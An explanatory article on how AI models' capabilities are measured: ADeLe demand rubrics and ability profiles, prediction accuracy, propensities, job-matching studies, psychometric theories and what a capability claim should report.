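1. They wrote 18 rubrics, which are scoring guides that describe demand levels from 0 (none) to 5+ and give examples of each. Eleven rubrics cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and its volume, meaning how long a competent person would need for it.
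2. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items on every rubric, which produced 289,944 ratings. The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. Fifteen language models attempted all the items.
4. For each model and each rubric, the researchers plotted the success rate at each demand level and fitted a falling curve. To isolate one ability at level 3, for example, they used only items that demanded level 3 of that ability and no more than level 3 of anything else.
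5. They read off the demand level at which the curve passes 50%. The 18 resulting numbers are the model's ability profile.

Volume has its own rubric because a longer task, such as a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks, gives a model more chances to make a mistake without requiring more ability. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess an item's correct answer.

An ability, like the size limit of Burden's maze-solving system, doesn't depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the items used for its natural-science curve correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If the test repeated each of the 699 hardest items 500 times, the model's score would drop below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would be the same.

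Using a language model as the rater is cheap but could introduce errors, so five people rated a sample of items and then agreed on a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings matched the consensus well, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models, so Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the version that Nature published under the same title, tested whether it failed more often on items it had misrated. They found almost no relationship on average. Ratings from a different model, DeepSeek-V3, predicted success about as well.

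The profiles differed in ways a single score would have hidden. Ability in the knowledge areas depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information, and answering questions about other people's minds, though only about 300 items tested the last of these.

### Do benchmarks measure what their builders claim?

The demand ratings also let evaluators inspect a benchmark before running any model on it. A benchmark meant to measure an ability should have items that span a range of demand levels for that ability and demand little of anything else. Zhou and colleagues found that many of the 20 benchmarks fail one or both requirements. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover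 such a narrow band of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

Researchers disagree about whether language models can reason partly because benchmarks with the same label differ in difficulty. According to the ADeLe Team, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much harder. A table of scores by domain has the same problem if it describes the questions only with a label such as "reasoning" or "law", since a low score may mean only that the questions in that domain were harder.

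Features that aren't abilities also predict much of a model's success. Zhou and colleagues could tell a model's likely successes from its likely failures much better than chance using only guessability, volume and unusualness. Leaving those three features out made predictions only slightly worse, however, because harder items tend to be longer and more unusual.

### How well do demand ratings predict success?

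For each model, the researchers trained a small statistical predictor on the demand ratings and the guessability rating. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does assigning the model's average accuracy to every question. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

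| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word statistics | One overall difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The demand ratings are most useful on unfamiliar material, where predictors based on the wording of the questions do much worse. They are also far cheaper once the ratings exist. Training the predictor took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned language model. On left-out benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from actual success rates by about four percentage points on average, compared with twelve for the fine-tuned model. (That is an average over many questions, so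 the predictions could still be badly wrong in a small domain.)

The last column shows how much the 18 rubrics add over a single rating, in which GPT-4o scored the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. That single rating scored 0.70 on left-out benchmarks, about 0.05 below the full set. Six of the 19 ratings did nearly as well as all of them. A few ratings may therefore be enough for prediction, and the main reason to keep the rest is that they can be used to explain why a model fails.

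The results were weaker for the models that most resemble today's. For o1, OpenAI's first full-size reasoning model, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on left-out benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The ADeLe Team's summary gives "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This probably refers to the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. On left-out tasks, it was 0.85 and 0.84.

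Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success directly from the profiles, without any training. Leaving out the term for guessing, their formula is

$$S = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(a_i - d_i)^r\right)^{1/r}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $a_i$ is the model's ability on dimension $i$, $d_i$ is the task's demand and $r$ controls how much a single shortfall matters. Take a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The second ability is two levels too low, so the model should probably fail. But an ordinary average, with $r = 1$, gives it a 67% chance of success. With $r = 0.25$, the best of the three values the researchers tried, the chance is still 57%. Averaging over abilities can hide a missing one in the same way that averaging over domains can hide a weak one.

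### What an ability profile leaves out

ADeLe's largest limitation for this purpose is that it makes the same prediction for any two questions with the same demand ratings. A question about a route across the date line and one about a route across Europe could have identical ratings, even if a model always got the first wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two phrasings of one question can lead to different answers but will usually have the same demand levels. ADeLe is therefore poor at finding a false rule that a model applies to easy questions, although it is good at finding weaknesses that grow with difficulty.

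The models are also old, all 15 dating from early 2025 or before, and the most accurate, o1, already answered 84% of the items correctly. The battery has few good items at level 5 or above, so ability scores above 5 are extrapolated. The extrapolation partly depends on the researchers' assumption that every model's success falls to zero by level 20. Today's much stronger models would probably score in that range. The researchers plan to extend the scale with a second set of rubrics for items now rated 5+. The current version also covers only text, with no images and few tasks like those agents perform.

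A model can have enough ability for a task and still fail because of its habits. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measured four such tendencies, or "propensities": risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. More ability never hurts, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. They therefore gave each task a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and modelled success as

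$$\Pr(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the model's propensity, $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the limits and $A$ scales the peak to 1. For example, a model has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds \$200, the same slight preference does no harm.

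The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and found that propensities measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. However, the researchers designed the test questions so that propensities would matter, so the benefit may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

### Matching profiles to jobs

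Employers need to know how well a model will do particular work, but few jobs have a ready-made set of test questions. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted ADeLe for this purpose in their report *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They chose 18 capabilities that most adults share, in four groups: memory, control of attention and planning, understanding of objects and space, and social communication. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work.

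This division of labour is sensible because employees know what their own work requires but are poor at predicting what an unfamiliar AI system can do. The two sets of results can also change separately, so an employer who gets a new model doesn't have to survey the staff again.

The AI systems' performance varied more across capabilities than across model families, which suggests that choosing the right tasks may matter more than choosing the right supplier. Employees in different kinds of work also identified a common core of capabilities. If most jobs have nearly the same importance ratings, though, the method will rank AI systems in nearly the same order for all of them, making it less useful for telling jobs apart.

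Prunty and colleagues themselves point out another weakness of the importance ratings, which show how much a capability matters relative to others but not how much of it the job needs. Suppose a job gives reasoning a weight of 60%, memory 30% and spatial understanding 10%, and a system has levels of 5, 5 and 0. A weighted average would give it 4.5 out of 5, even if the job can't be done without some spatial understanding. The researchers recommend using the scores to choose tasks for a pilot, which would still be necessary.

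### Every score assumes a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson, in *Position*, argue that nobody can read a capability directly off a benchmark. Even reporting the average assumes that every question is equally informative and that errors are random noise around a true ability. Psychologists have developed several alternatives for human tests:

- Item response theory gives more credit for success on harder questions.
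- Cognitive diagnostic models infer which skills a test-taker has mastered. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for instance, requires both addition and subtraction. These models allow for slips by people who have the skills and lucky guesses by people who don't.
- Bayesian networks add links between skills, so that weakness in one can explain weakness in another.

All of these methods treat errors as random once a person's abilities are taken into account. Language models violate that assumption because their mistakes often depend systematically on wording, settings or the earlier conversation. Jo and Wilson add terms for these effects, but estimating them requires several versions of each question. Most benchmarks have only one version, usually in the style of the same few writers.

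To show that the choice of theory matters, one study applied four theories to the same results from seven small open models on eight tasks. The models' rankings were mostly the same under average accuracy and item response theory. But one Qwen model was equally accurate at recognising sarcasm and at judging whether any of several words belonged to a category. Item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate for sarcasm because those questions were easier.

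The results of the two skill-based theories differed more sharply. Several AI models did badly at recommending films. Under the diagnostic model, the only possible explanation was poor social reasoning. The network also allowed for poor knowledge of the world, so the AI models' scores for social reasoning were much higher under it. A reader who saw only one of these analyses might try to fix the wrong weakness. Eight tasks are very few for separating skills, and the researchers drew up the list of skills themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the conclusions can change with the theory than that either conclusion is right.

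One proposed remedy is an Evaluation Card, on which evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean, which skills or domains the tasks cover, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory. The card would reveal many hidden assumptions, but an evaluator could complete it without reporting any weak domains.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns's 2025 master's thesis, tries to improve the theory by combining two kinds of statistical model. Standard factor models don't account for the size of a language model, so the main "capability" they find often just reflects size. Models based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size, don't account for measurement error in the benchmarks, so they tend to fit the quirks of particular tests. In Kearns's combined model, size influences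 a few capabilities, and these produce the scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the combined model fitted better than a plain factor model and was more accurate than the scaling-law approach at predicting results on benchmarks it hadn't been fitted to.

Kearns also suggests that using many benchmarks should reduce the effect of flaws in any one of them. That works for independent flaws, but averaging can't remove a mistake that entered several benchmarks from the same source. The method also requires knowing the models' sizes, so it is hard to apply to the strongest commercial systems.

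### What evaluators publish now

Jo and Wilson find that nearly all AI evaluations report simple averages. Zhou and colleagues point out that even radar charts, which have a spoke for each "capability", usually show accuracy on some collection of questions. Harder questions would shrink the chart without any change in the model.

Some evaluators publish results by domain. AGORA, a benchmark of office documents, reports accuracy and the number of questions for each of its eight fields, so readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves. The domain comparisons from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mainly show which model is ahead.

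NIST treats breaking results down by segment as optional. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues cite 2025 work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, alongside ADeLe as part of a move from benchmark scores to underlying capabilities. Capability scales can make progress easier for governments to follow, but a broad capability level can hide a weak domain just as an average can.

### What a capability claim should state

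The evidence on sampling, background conditions and faulty items suggests a short list of things that anyone who claims a capability should state:

1. The domain, with a description of which questions belong to it, fixed before the test.
2. The conditions, including the exact model version, prompt, tools, token limit and grader.
3. The number of questions and how the evaluator chose them, especially whether anyone removed those that models could already solve.
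4. The uncertainty, both from the limited number of questions and from differences between repeated runs.
5. The worst results, with examples of the wrong answers.
6. What the evaluator did not test.

For the travel agency, a claim about model A might read: "Model A answered 420 of 500 travel questions correctly (84%, with a 95% interval of 81% to 87%), without web search and with one attempt per question. Its weakest domain was routes, where it answered 40 of 100 correctly (95% interval of 31% to 50%). All 60 mistakes there involved the International Date Line. We did not test rebooking, questions in languages other than English, or whether the mistakes recur on repeated runs."

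The sentence about the date line is the most useful one in the claim because the agency can act on it immediately by sending those routes to a person or to model B. It is also the sentence that automatic scoring is least likely to produce.

### The case for a single number

Many people who read evaluations only need to choose quickly between models, and a single number is enough for that. It is easy to produce and compare, and if the evaluator fixes its formula in advance, a developer can't choose the most flattering domain after seeing the results. It also predicts scores on individual benchmarks fairly well, because scores on established benchmarks rise together. Jo and Wilson accept that developers who want to try many ideas quickly can reasonably use rough averages, as long as they don't later present those averages as evidence of something broader.

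Detailed reports have drawbacks that are easy to miss. Each extra domain needs its own questions and checked answers, and adds to the risk of false alarms. A developer can also bury a bad result in a long document and truthfully say it was published. Better sampling can reduce some of the work. Zhou and colleagues cut ADeLe from 16,108 items to 6,179 by removing most of the items with near-duplicate demand ratings, and obtained nearly the same profiles. But this is risky if the aim is to find errors unrelated to demand, because questions that look redundant by their ratings may be the only ones that expose a false rule.

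A short summary can avoid most of these problems if it gives the worst well-measured result as well as the average. For model A, the summary would be "84% overall, 40% on routes". The full table can go in a data file for anyone who wants to apply their own weights.
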